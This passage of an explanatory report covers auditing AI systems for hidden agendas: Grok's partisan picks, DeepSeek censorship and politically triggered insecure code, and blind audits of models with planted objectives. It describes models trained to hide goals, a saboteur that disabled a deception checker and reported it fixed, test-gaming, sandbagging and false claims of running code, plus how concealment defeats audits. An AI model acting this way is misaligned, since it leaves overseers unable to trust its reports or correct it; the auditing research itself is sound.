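Grok's Republican choices are harder to explain this way, because they go against the usual direction. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had noticeably changed in response to the new politics in Washington. In November 2025, the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok was recommending a straight Democratic ticket to users who uploaded sample ballots. By October 2026, Grok was recommending Republicans. The earlier evidence consists of screenshots and the questions were different,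 so this may not be a real reversal. If it is, a change at the company probably caused it.

A deliberate change might not be a hidden agenda, because Musk has openly promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and users who know this have some warning. An undisclosed instruction or training target that favours Republican candidates would be hidden. Musk's donations of more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms suggest a possible motive, but they are not evidence that anyone altered the model.

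SpaceXAI could narrow this down with little effort by publishing the 1,240 tokens and letting an auditor put Convovo's question to successive versions of Grok, with the same search results each time. If the Republican lean appeared suddenly in one version, the auditor would know which training changes and internal messages to examine.

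## DeepSeek: what open weights do and do not reveal

Convovo could only send Grok questions and read its answers. Auditors can do much more with the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because it publishes their weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model and run it privately, with full white-box access. The downloaded copy never changes, so a second team can test the same model years later, which nobody can do with TikTok's feed.

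*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), accuses DeepSeek of "covertly" manipulating results to match CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Some US officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors. Open weights help auditors check the first accusation much more than the second.

### A public duty with secret details

China's censorship rules for chatbots are public. Since 2023, providers have had to "uphold core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, explains how the rules work in practice. Before launching a service, a company must submit a test of 2,000 questions. Its model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than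 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, but the list is not public.

The aim is therefore on record, and only the details are hidden. But someone who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan may not know about these rules, and the answer doesn't have to mention them.

### Censorship in the weights

A chatbot's answers can be censored by the model itself or by a filter around it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of R1, DeepSeek's best-known model, that used 646 politically sensitive prompts sent through the company's own API. Some prompts returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which appears to come from an outer filter.

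Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1's weights directly in *R1dacted* to find out what the model does without that filter. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that at least one of three Western models had flagged as harmful. This step mattered because an existing collection of prompts about the CCP contained many dangerous requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had censored about 83% of it too. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited a positive statement about China in response to 97% of the remaining prompts, and refused the rest. The censorship persists when people run R1 on their own machines, so it does not depend on DeepSeek's servers.

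A model might also give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. They mainly used two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. The models revealed more when they continued plain text instead of replying in a chat, saw examples of truthful answers, or received further training in honesty on unrelated topics. The strongest techniques also worked on a DeepSeek model, though none eliminated false answers. The Qwen models were good at recognising which of their own answers were false.

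Ignorance therefore does not explain the falsehoods. Other researchers have changed the censorship by altering models' internal activity. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this could remove or introduce political refusals in a Qwen model, and *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes a similar result in a small model trained on R1's answers. But a pattern that accompanies censorship need not cause it. According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), R1 skipped its reasoning in almost every refusal. Yet when researchers forced it to skip reasoning on harmless topics, it refused only 3 of 100 requests.

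The censorship doesn't always pass to models that other companies build. CTGT, an American AI firm, trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The smaller model did not inherit the censorship, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official messaging. The methods may explain the difference, since developers who modify a Chinese model start with its weights, whereas CTGT used only the model's answers. CTGT tested just one pair of models, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it makes customised models.

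### The US government's measurements

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

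CAISI expanded its questions for a second round in December 2025, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. This time it measured the share of CCP talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI found a similar Chinese-language score for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, and called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not CCP narratives. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report on another Chinese model, has no section on them either.

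CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win. Its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates". Political leaders can also influence what the public learns. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the department's leadership was undecided.

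These interests are a good reason to check other measurements, and several have similar results. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also found R1-0528 more compliant than earlier versions of R1, which had at least tried to answer some sensitive questions in depth. The available Chinese text can't have changed much in the four months between the two releases, so DeepSeek probably changed how it trained the model. The weights do not show whether a regulator asked for the change.

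More recent results are less uniform. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of questions for the evaluation company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing, and some American ones repeated its narratives. Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when told they were working for a company in the United States.

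Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when Ozerov asked in Chinese, although the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Part of the gap between languages may come from the text that all models learn from. The scoring is also debatable, because it counts an answer as pro-China if it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", and such an answer can sometimes be accurate.

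### Insecure code for Tibet

The evidence above concerns political answers, but in November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words could also make R1 write less secure code. This is more alarming because attackers can exploit insecure code to steal data or take over a system, which could harm people who never ask the model about politics.

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights so that DeepSeek's filters could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. In some versions they told the model only that it was a coding assistant, and in others they added an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Tibet". They sent every combination five times, for a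 total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code for security. Its verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

| Condition | Result for R1 |
|---|---|
| No added details | 19% of answers had vulnerable code |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities |
| Code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China | R1 refused 45% of requests |

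The increase for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It sent each version of the prompt 250 times, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, a gap this large between two groups of 250 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 altered prompts, three or four such gaps could appear even if the details had no effect. But chance explains the wider pattern less convincingly, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects the CCP considers sensitive.

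CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from publicity about new threats, but its explanation was cautious. It said it "lacks sufficient information" to establish the cause and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that training in official views might have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association had affected its other work.

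### A failed replication

An attempt to repeat the finding failed. A researcher on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, all of which compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control:

- grading code from 1 to 5 for security, as CrowdStrike had done
- asking a simpler yes-or-no question about a particular flaw
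- testing whether R1 became worse at programming in general
- running 282 samples from a public security test, which uses a program instead of a language model to find flaws.

None showed a noticeable difference, but the results are only modest evidence against CrowdStrike's claim. The first approach used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per condition. With samples that small, a real increase from 19% to 27% would fail to reach statistical significance about seven times in ten. The grader also rated 85% of the ordinary code as vulnerable, so sensitive words could not have raised the rate much. The researchers had no background in security, and they point out that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

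Both teams could use the same weights, so a change in the model cannot explain their disagreement. The likely causes are differences in the tasks, graders or settings, or chance. CrowdStrike could narrow these down by publishing its tasks and R1's answers. Until another team reproduces the effect, it is better to treat it as a possible flaw in one 2025 model than as an established property of DeepSeek's models.

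### Duty, side effect or payload

If the effect is real, it could have arisen in more than one way. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to censor itself to obey the law, and this training may have accidentally damaged unrelated skills. Or somebody may have deliberately planted a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
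|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to censor | Refusals and official phrases on regulated subjects, in other Chinese companies' models too, with no effect on code | DeepSeek's test questions, keyword list and censorship training data |
| Side effect of censorship training | Irregular errors in unrelated tasks, which appear only after the censorship training | Copies of the model from before and after that training |
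| Deliberate payload | Useful, repeatable flaws whenever the trigger appears, and normal code otherwise | Training examples that pair the trigger with flawed code, or instructions to staff |

The legal duty explains the political answers well, because the law requires this behaviour and several Chinese companies' models show something similar. But none of the rules CEIAS describes requires insecure code, so the CrowdStrike finding needs another explanation.

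Some evidence suggests that censorship training can have unplanned effects. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek V3.2 replaced much of the answer with official Chinese messaging about a quarter of the time, even when the question was about a country such as Estonia. China's rules give companies little reason to want this, so the models have probably learned to react to a subject such as human rights whichever country the question is about. But an AI model scored the answers, and CEIAS reached the four models through a service whose providers may add their own instructions.

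*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 partly on insecure code. The model then behaved well in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when the system prompt concerned coding. This shows that narrow training can leave an unintended behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. But in this experiment training on insecure code led to harmful answers, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that political training led the model to write insecure code.

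Two findings about a smaller model trained on R1's answers cast doubt on the side-effect explanation. CrowdStrike found that the model's code often showed even stronger biases than R1's, while Casademunt and colleagues found that it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 on censored subjects. If censorship caused the insecure code, the less censored model should probably have shown a weaker effect. The two teams measured different things, so these findings don't refute the explanation.

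A deliberate payload is the least likely explanation. The Chinese government has a motive to break into Uyghur and Falun Gong websites, and in one test R1 built a site for Uyghurs that left its administration page open to anybody. But R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, and a refusal gives an attacker no flawed code to exploit. R1's code for a Tibetan bank was invalid, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. A saboteur would probably also choose a less obvious trigger than "Tibet". Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence to support the fear of backdoors in Chinese models.

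Open weights may not be enough to rule out a hidden agenda. An auditor can test any input they think might trigger it, but the actual trigger could be an arbitrary string of characters, and methods for searching a model's internals may miss it. The weights also contain no record of who chose the training data or why.

Outsiders could test the side-effect explanation without DeepSeek's help. They could train an uncensored model to give the Chinese government's official answers, then check whether its code for Tibetan customers became less secure than its code for everyone else. They could also weaken the censorship in R1 and repeat CrowdStrike's requests. If the security gap appeared in the first test and shrank in the second, there would be little need to assume anyone planted it.

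## Blind tests on models with a planted objective

CrowdStrike and the researchers who failed to repeat its finding could not check who was right, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows what its developers intended. Blind tests avoid this problem. One group of researchers trains a hidden aim, or planted objective, into a model, and a second group investigates the model without knowing the aim. The first group can then check the second group's conclusions. With enough models and auditors, these tests give a success rate, which no audit of TikTok or Grok can provide.

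### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an aim related to its own training. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has a flaw, a chatbot can exploit it to earn high scores, even with answers that users dislike.

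Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. One document claim, for example, was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly review of research papers, reports that the model also exploited the other five. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when asked about it.

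Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only use the API.

| Access | Number of teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | 2 | Both found the objective |
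| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 1 | Found the objective |
| Ordinary API access | 1 | Did not find the objective |

The result fits the view that auditors need more than ordinary black-box access. But only one team was limited to the API, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

### How the teams found it

Two of the successful teams used **sparse autoencoders**, tools for reading a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces thousands of numbers at each step. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so an auditor can learn very little from the raw numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Each feature ideally responds to one subject, such as cooking or French grammar, and researchers label it by looking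 at the passages that activate it most.

An auditor can then check which features are active while the model answers ordinary questions. In the 2025 game, both teams quickly found features related to flaws in reward models. These features were active even during unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, so the teams knew where to look next.

**Searches of training data** can be even more direct, because the made-up documents described the flaws openly, but the auditor has to find those documents among a huge number of others. A keyword search works only if the auditor guesses a useful word, and few people would think to search for "chocolate". A semantic search, which matches passages by meaning, lets the auditor look for something vaguer, such as text about what AI systems get rewarded for. When Anthropic's researchers compared eight techniques after the game, data analysis and sparse autoencoders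 worked best.

The third successful team used **prefilling**, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team wrote an opening that imitated private notes and included the words "I should remember not to mention", and the model's continuation revealed the objective.

The researchers also had some success with **sampling other personas**. A chat model continues text in which hidden markers show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. An auditor who controls the markers can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks told VentureBeat that "sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans." The model had learned to keep the secret as the assistant, but it had not been trained to keep it when writing as the user.

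This trick may be easy to defeat. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the original game, 1.2% of the user messages the model simulated revealed something about the flaws, as did 11.4% of samples in which it continued a third-person description of "the assistant". In the new model, both rates dropped to almost zero after the researchers trained it to resist questioning.

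One sparse autoencoder feature still offered a clue, becoming active when the new model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But it also responded to ordinary text about chemistry and machine learning. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know.

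### Five models and one auditor

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether the audits it runs on its own models before release would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. The researchers prepared five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and the other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. When asked to repair a crashing program that scanned AI output for signs of deception, one of the three changed the program so that it no longer checked for deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

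In the first stage of the audit, an AI auditor called Petri put the models through invented scenarios and scored the resulting conversations, about 2,100 in all. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models.

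Petri on its own flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, and had nearly always scored those individual transcripts correctly. But averaging the scores hid this evidence. In an invented example, a saboteur scores 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour in 20 conversations and 2 in the other 1,980, for an average of 2.07. A benign but erratic model that scores 2.1 every time looks slightly worse. Petri's written summaries also left out the most incriminating examples for these two models. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those that Petri had marked as bizarre.

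Political audits have the same weakness. If a chatbot slants its answers only when a user mentions a particular race, its average score over thousands of political questions may look normal. An auditor should therefore read the most extreme answers in addition to calculating the average.

The benign models also drew suspicion. One gave a clearly false and misleading report while monitoring another system. Bowman could not find a second clear example, so he kept his estimate of the chance of sabotage below 50%, but he would have investigated further in a real audit. Both benign models misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells, so they might have looked guilty too if he had compared them only with that version.

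This test was easy in some respects. Bowman works for Anthropic, so he was not an outside auditor, and the saboteurs had not been trained to evade detection. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to detect with Petri. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When the researchers later prompted one saboteur with the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

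### 56 models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the model from the 2025 game to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing it.

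AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and put each one into four models. Two learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and two from conversations that demonstrated it. Within each pair, one model was trained more effectively not to confess.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of every run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results.

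| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

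White-box tools helped in some cases. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In that group, the agent with ordinary chat discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But it succeeded in 15 with batches of prefilled answers, which required no access to the model's internals.

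The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

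Some tools produced accurate evidence that did not lead the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never used that tool, though it was useful. It also wasted prefills by starting the model's answers with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

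Other tools distracted the agent. Steering adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while the model generates text, here a pattern associated with honest answers. This often produced confessions to faults that the model did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When the agent had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

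The agent also misread good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Another model became increasingly excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

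Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so the rates describe one inexpensive auditor and are not a limit on what auditing can achieve. However, the test is generous in allowing ten guesses per run, since an agent can succeed while making nine false accusations. An accusation against a real company would need to be more precise.

### Why prompts worked here and failed in 2025

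The 2025 team that could only send prompts found nothing. It had ordinary API access, so its closest equivalent in AuditBench is the agent with chat alone, which failed in almost two thirds of its runs. The team's result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with AuditBench's finding that the best tools used only prompts.

The more successful tools needed control over the raw text that the model received. The auditor had to be able to start the model's answer (a prefill), write in the user's place or remove the chat format. These techniques still count as black-box access, but companies that run closed chatbots do not usually offer all of them. In the 2025 game, the team without sparse autoencoders also had this control and succeeded with a prefill.

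Auditors are also more likely to find evidence of a flaw if they take more samples. In the 2025 game, 1.2% of simulated user messages revealed something about the flaws. If each message is independent, an auditor who samples five has about a 6% chance of seeing a revealing one (1 − 0.988⁵), while an auditor who samples 100 has about a 70% chance. AuditBench's batch tools made it easy to take 100 samples.

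Many of the AuditBench models were also vulnerable to these techniques. The techniques helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can easily reproduce them when it continues plain text. The advantage almost disappeared on the models with the best concealment, as it did for persona sampling in the 2025 replication. Prompt-based tools were the best that AuditBench tested, but a developer who wants to hide an agenda could train a model to resist them.

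### A loyalty to one politician

Some behaviours in AuditBench appear in almost every conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested one that appears much more rarely and is closer to the political accusations people make against chatbots. They gave versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 a secret loyalty to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

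The researchers audited the models with five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and simulated user messages. They tried each technique 30 times on every model and varied how much the auditor knew:

- **Neither the beneficiary nor the trigger:** 0% of attempts detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew that models can have secret loyalties.
- **The trigger but not the beneficiary:** still 0%.
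- **The beneficiary but not the trigger:** between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and the technique.
- **Both:** up to 33%, although by this stage the auditor was confirming a loyalty and no longer searching for one.

A rate of 17% means 5 attempts out of 30. The zeros are limited evidence, since 30 attempts can easily miss a behaviour that appears 5% of the time. Still, knowing who would benefit helped more than knowing when the loyalty would appear. This is mildly encouraging for audits of real systems, because people who accuse a chatbot of a political agenda nearly always name the party or person it supposedly serves.

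Clean models can also look loyal. Using Petri with full knowledge of the beneficiary and the trigger, the researchers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest model that had been given the loyalty, and loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the clean version of that model. A small model may go along with an extreme user, whichever politician benefits. An auditor who examined only the clean model could have found many alarming answers and wrongly concluded that it had a planted loyalty.

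The fixed techniques produced no confirmed detections on clean models, but this result depended on human review. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and 35 of these were false alarms. Pressing a model with questions that suggest a hidden loyalty can produce a false confession, so a confession is weak evidence unless its details are correct.

### Matched comparisons and training data

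Auditors can better separate real loyalty from general agreeableness by repeating the same test and changing only the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger did this on their medium-sized model with the five fixed techniques and full knowledge of the trigger. They detected loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of attempts and to each of four other politicians in 4% to 8%, but with only 50 attempts per politician, the margins of error overlap. The result was much clearer in a larger test with prepared conversations, where the model showed the loyal behaviour in about 70% of conversations that matched the trigger and in none of 100 about other politicians.

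The prepared conversations worked because the researchers already knew the trigger. An outsider would have to try many combinations of politicians and triggers. Testing 50 politicians and 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A well-funded team could run that many, but the search could succeed only if the real trigger was among the 100.

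Checking the training data was far more efficient. The researchers mixed conversations that taught the loyalty with ordinary ones, then had an AI model rate 100 random conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, the AI model gave its highest rating to seven, five of which were genuine examples. When the share was one in 32, it gave that rating to three, one of which was genuine. It missed many others, but an auditor needs only one good example to start an investigation.

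These training conversations encouraged extreme actions, so they were easy to recognise. A faint preference for one party across thousands of polite answers would probably attract less attention. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could disguise the data. An outside auditor can check the data only if the company shares it, and even DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, does not share its training data.

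Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of it, a technique called model diffing. If a developer adds a hidden behaviour to an ordinary model, the differences between the two versions should point to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two such methods on AuditBench. One, which isolates the largest pattern in the changes to the weights, greatly improved detection for models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from conversations.

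The second method compares the probabilities that the two versions give to possible next words, then exaggerates the difference. A word that the altered model favours only slightly more than the original does, and would rarely write, can then appear in its output. This method worked about as well as the first and does not require access to the weights. It can also work without the earlier version, if the auditor compares the model with a reference that has received a prompt about safety. That would help when a company does not release its earlier models, provided the auditor can see the probabilities.

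### Open searches and named accusations

In an open search, the auditor looks for anything wrong with a model. The four teams in the 2025 game and the AuditBench agent had this task. When an accusation names a behaviour or a beneficiary, the auditor only has to test for that. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* found that effective audits of language models needed some hint about where the bad behaviour might appear.

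Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test for named behaviours that does not require the auditor to know the trigger. It relies on the idea that a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. The test has three steps:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
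2. The auditor trains the suspect model on them briefly, while allowing only a small part of its adjustable numbers to change.
3. The auditor does the same with a control, either a similar model without the behaviour or a set of examples of an unrelated behaviour, and compares the results.

If the part that can change is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily. The best size was usually between 3% and 25%.

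Kane and colleagues also tried the test on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. With 5% of the adjustable numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. For two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%. The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from. However, the researchers had selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so the test may work less well on fainter behaviours. They also have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

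Auditors could use this approach to test accusations of a hidden political agenda. They could briefly train one copy of a chatbot on answers that openly favour Republicans and another on equally partisan answers for Democrats, then compare how quickly each copy learns. But a chatbot that had acquired a lean by accident would also learn one side faster, so the test could confirm a hidden tendency without showing that anyone had put it there.

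### False alarms

AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model, because all 56 of its models were given a hidden behavior. For a real company, a false accusation matters as much as a missed agenda.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured both missed detections and false alarms in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

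The researchers who built the benign models gave them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The auditors mistook some of these quirks for signs of deception, and the quirks also set off false alarms in a tool that monitored the models' internal activity. Commercial chatbots have accidental quirks too, so an auditor who treats every oddity as a sign of deception is likely to accuse many of them.

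The auditors flagged one of two sandbaggers (50%) and all three benign models (100%), a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Taken literally, this means that a flag from this team made a model slightly more likely to be benign. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, but there is no sign that the flags were informative. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, Bowman was confident about all three saboteurs and neither benign model. The saboteurs in his test made no effort to hide, whereas the institute's researchers were trying to fool the auditors.

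### How realistic the planted objectives are

In all these experiments, people planted the hidden behaviour. This is fairly realistic if an operator is the suspect, because an operator would also have to put the agenda into the model somehow. It is less realistic for an objective that a model develops on its own during training, since such an objective might be spread more thinly through the network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours would also succeed on natural ones.

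Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further on one subject. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that this leaves unrealistically clear traces, so the behaviour may be too easy to find. A company with an agenda could mix the relevant examples into its normal training, where they would stand out less.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method affects whether a planted quirk can be detected. The researchers used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with four tools that read the models' internal activity. Success varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks mixed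 into a model's normal training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and quirks learned from another model's answers were generally harder still. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large commercial models.

Most of the test models were either small or made no effort to hide. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Anthropic's sabotage models, though much more capable, sometimes wrote down their intentions. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, but they weren't trained against every tool an auditor might use. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* found that instructions designed to defeat an audit can lead both black-box and white-box methods to confident wrong answers.

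## What access each kind of claim requires

The auditors who found planted objectives usually had access to the training data or model weights, or at least controlled the raw text the model received. Someone who suspects TikTok or ChatGPT of a hidden agenda normally has only a user account. Whether an account is enough depends on which part of the accusation they want to test.

| Claim | Least access that can support it | Least access that can count against it | Case |
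|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | Black-box access, through test accounts or repeated questions | The same, for the users, period and measure that the accusation names | Automated accounts found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024 |
| Cause | Random assignment of users to different versions of the system | The same, with enough users to detect the suspected effect | Researchers assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed in 2023 |
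| Aim | One genuine internal record, such as an instruction or a log entry | Complete, dated records of training, changes and staff decisions, which an outsider has checked | xAI admitted in May 2025 that Grok's system prompt had contained a political instruction; no accused company has opened complete records |
| Concealment | A record or test result that contradicts what the company tells users | Public statements in which the company discloses the aim | Tests in 2010 contradicted Google's public denial; Gab openly advertises its chatbot's conservative principles |

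Outsiders can often test the first two claims without the company's help, as the experiment on X showed. Where a platform offers only one feed, the company has to run the experiment or let someone else run it.

Ruling out a hidden aim requires more access than confirming one, because the auditor needs records complete enough that no instruction could be missing. If the model, rather than its operator, is suspected of having the aim, auditors have to infer it from the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data.

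### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, when most outside audits of leading models relied on it. Auditors test the inputs they think of, so the results partly reflect their choices. Without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs.

An auditor with only black-box access also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Researchers could trace R1's censorship to the model itself because DeepSeek had published the weights.

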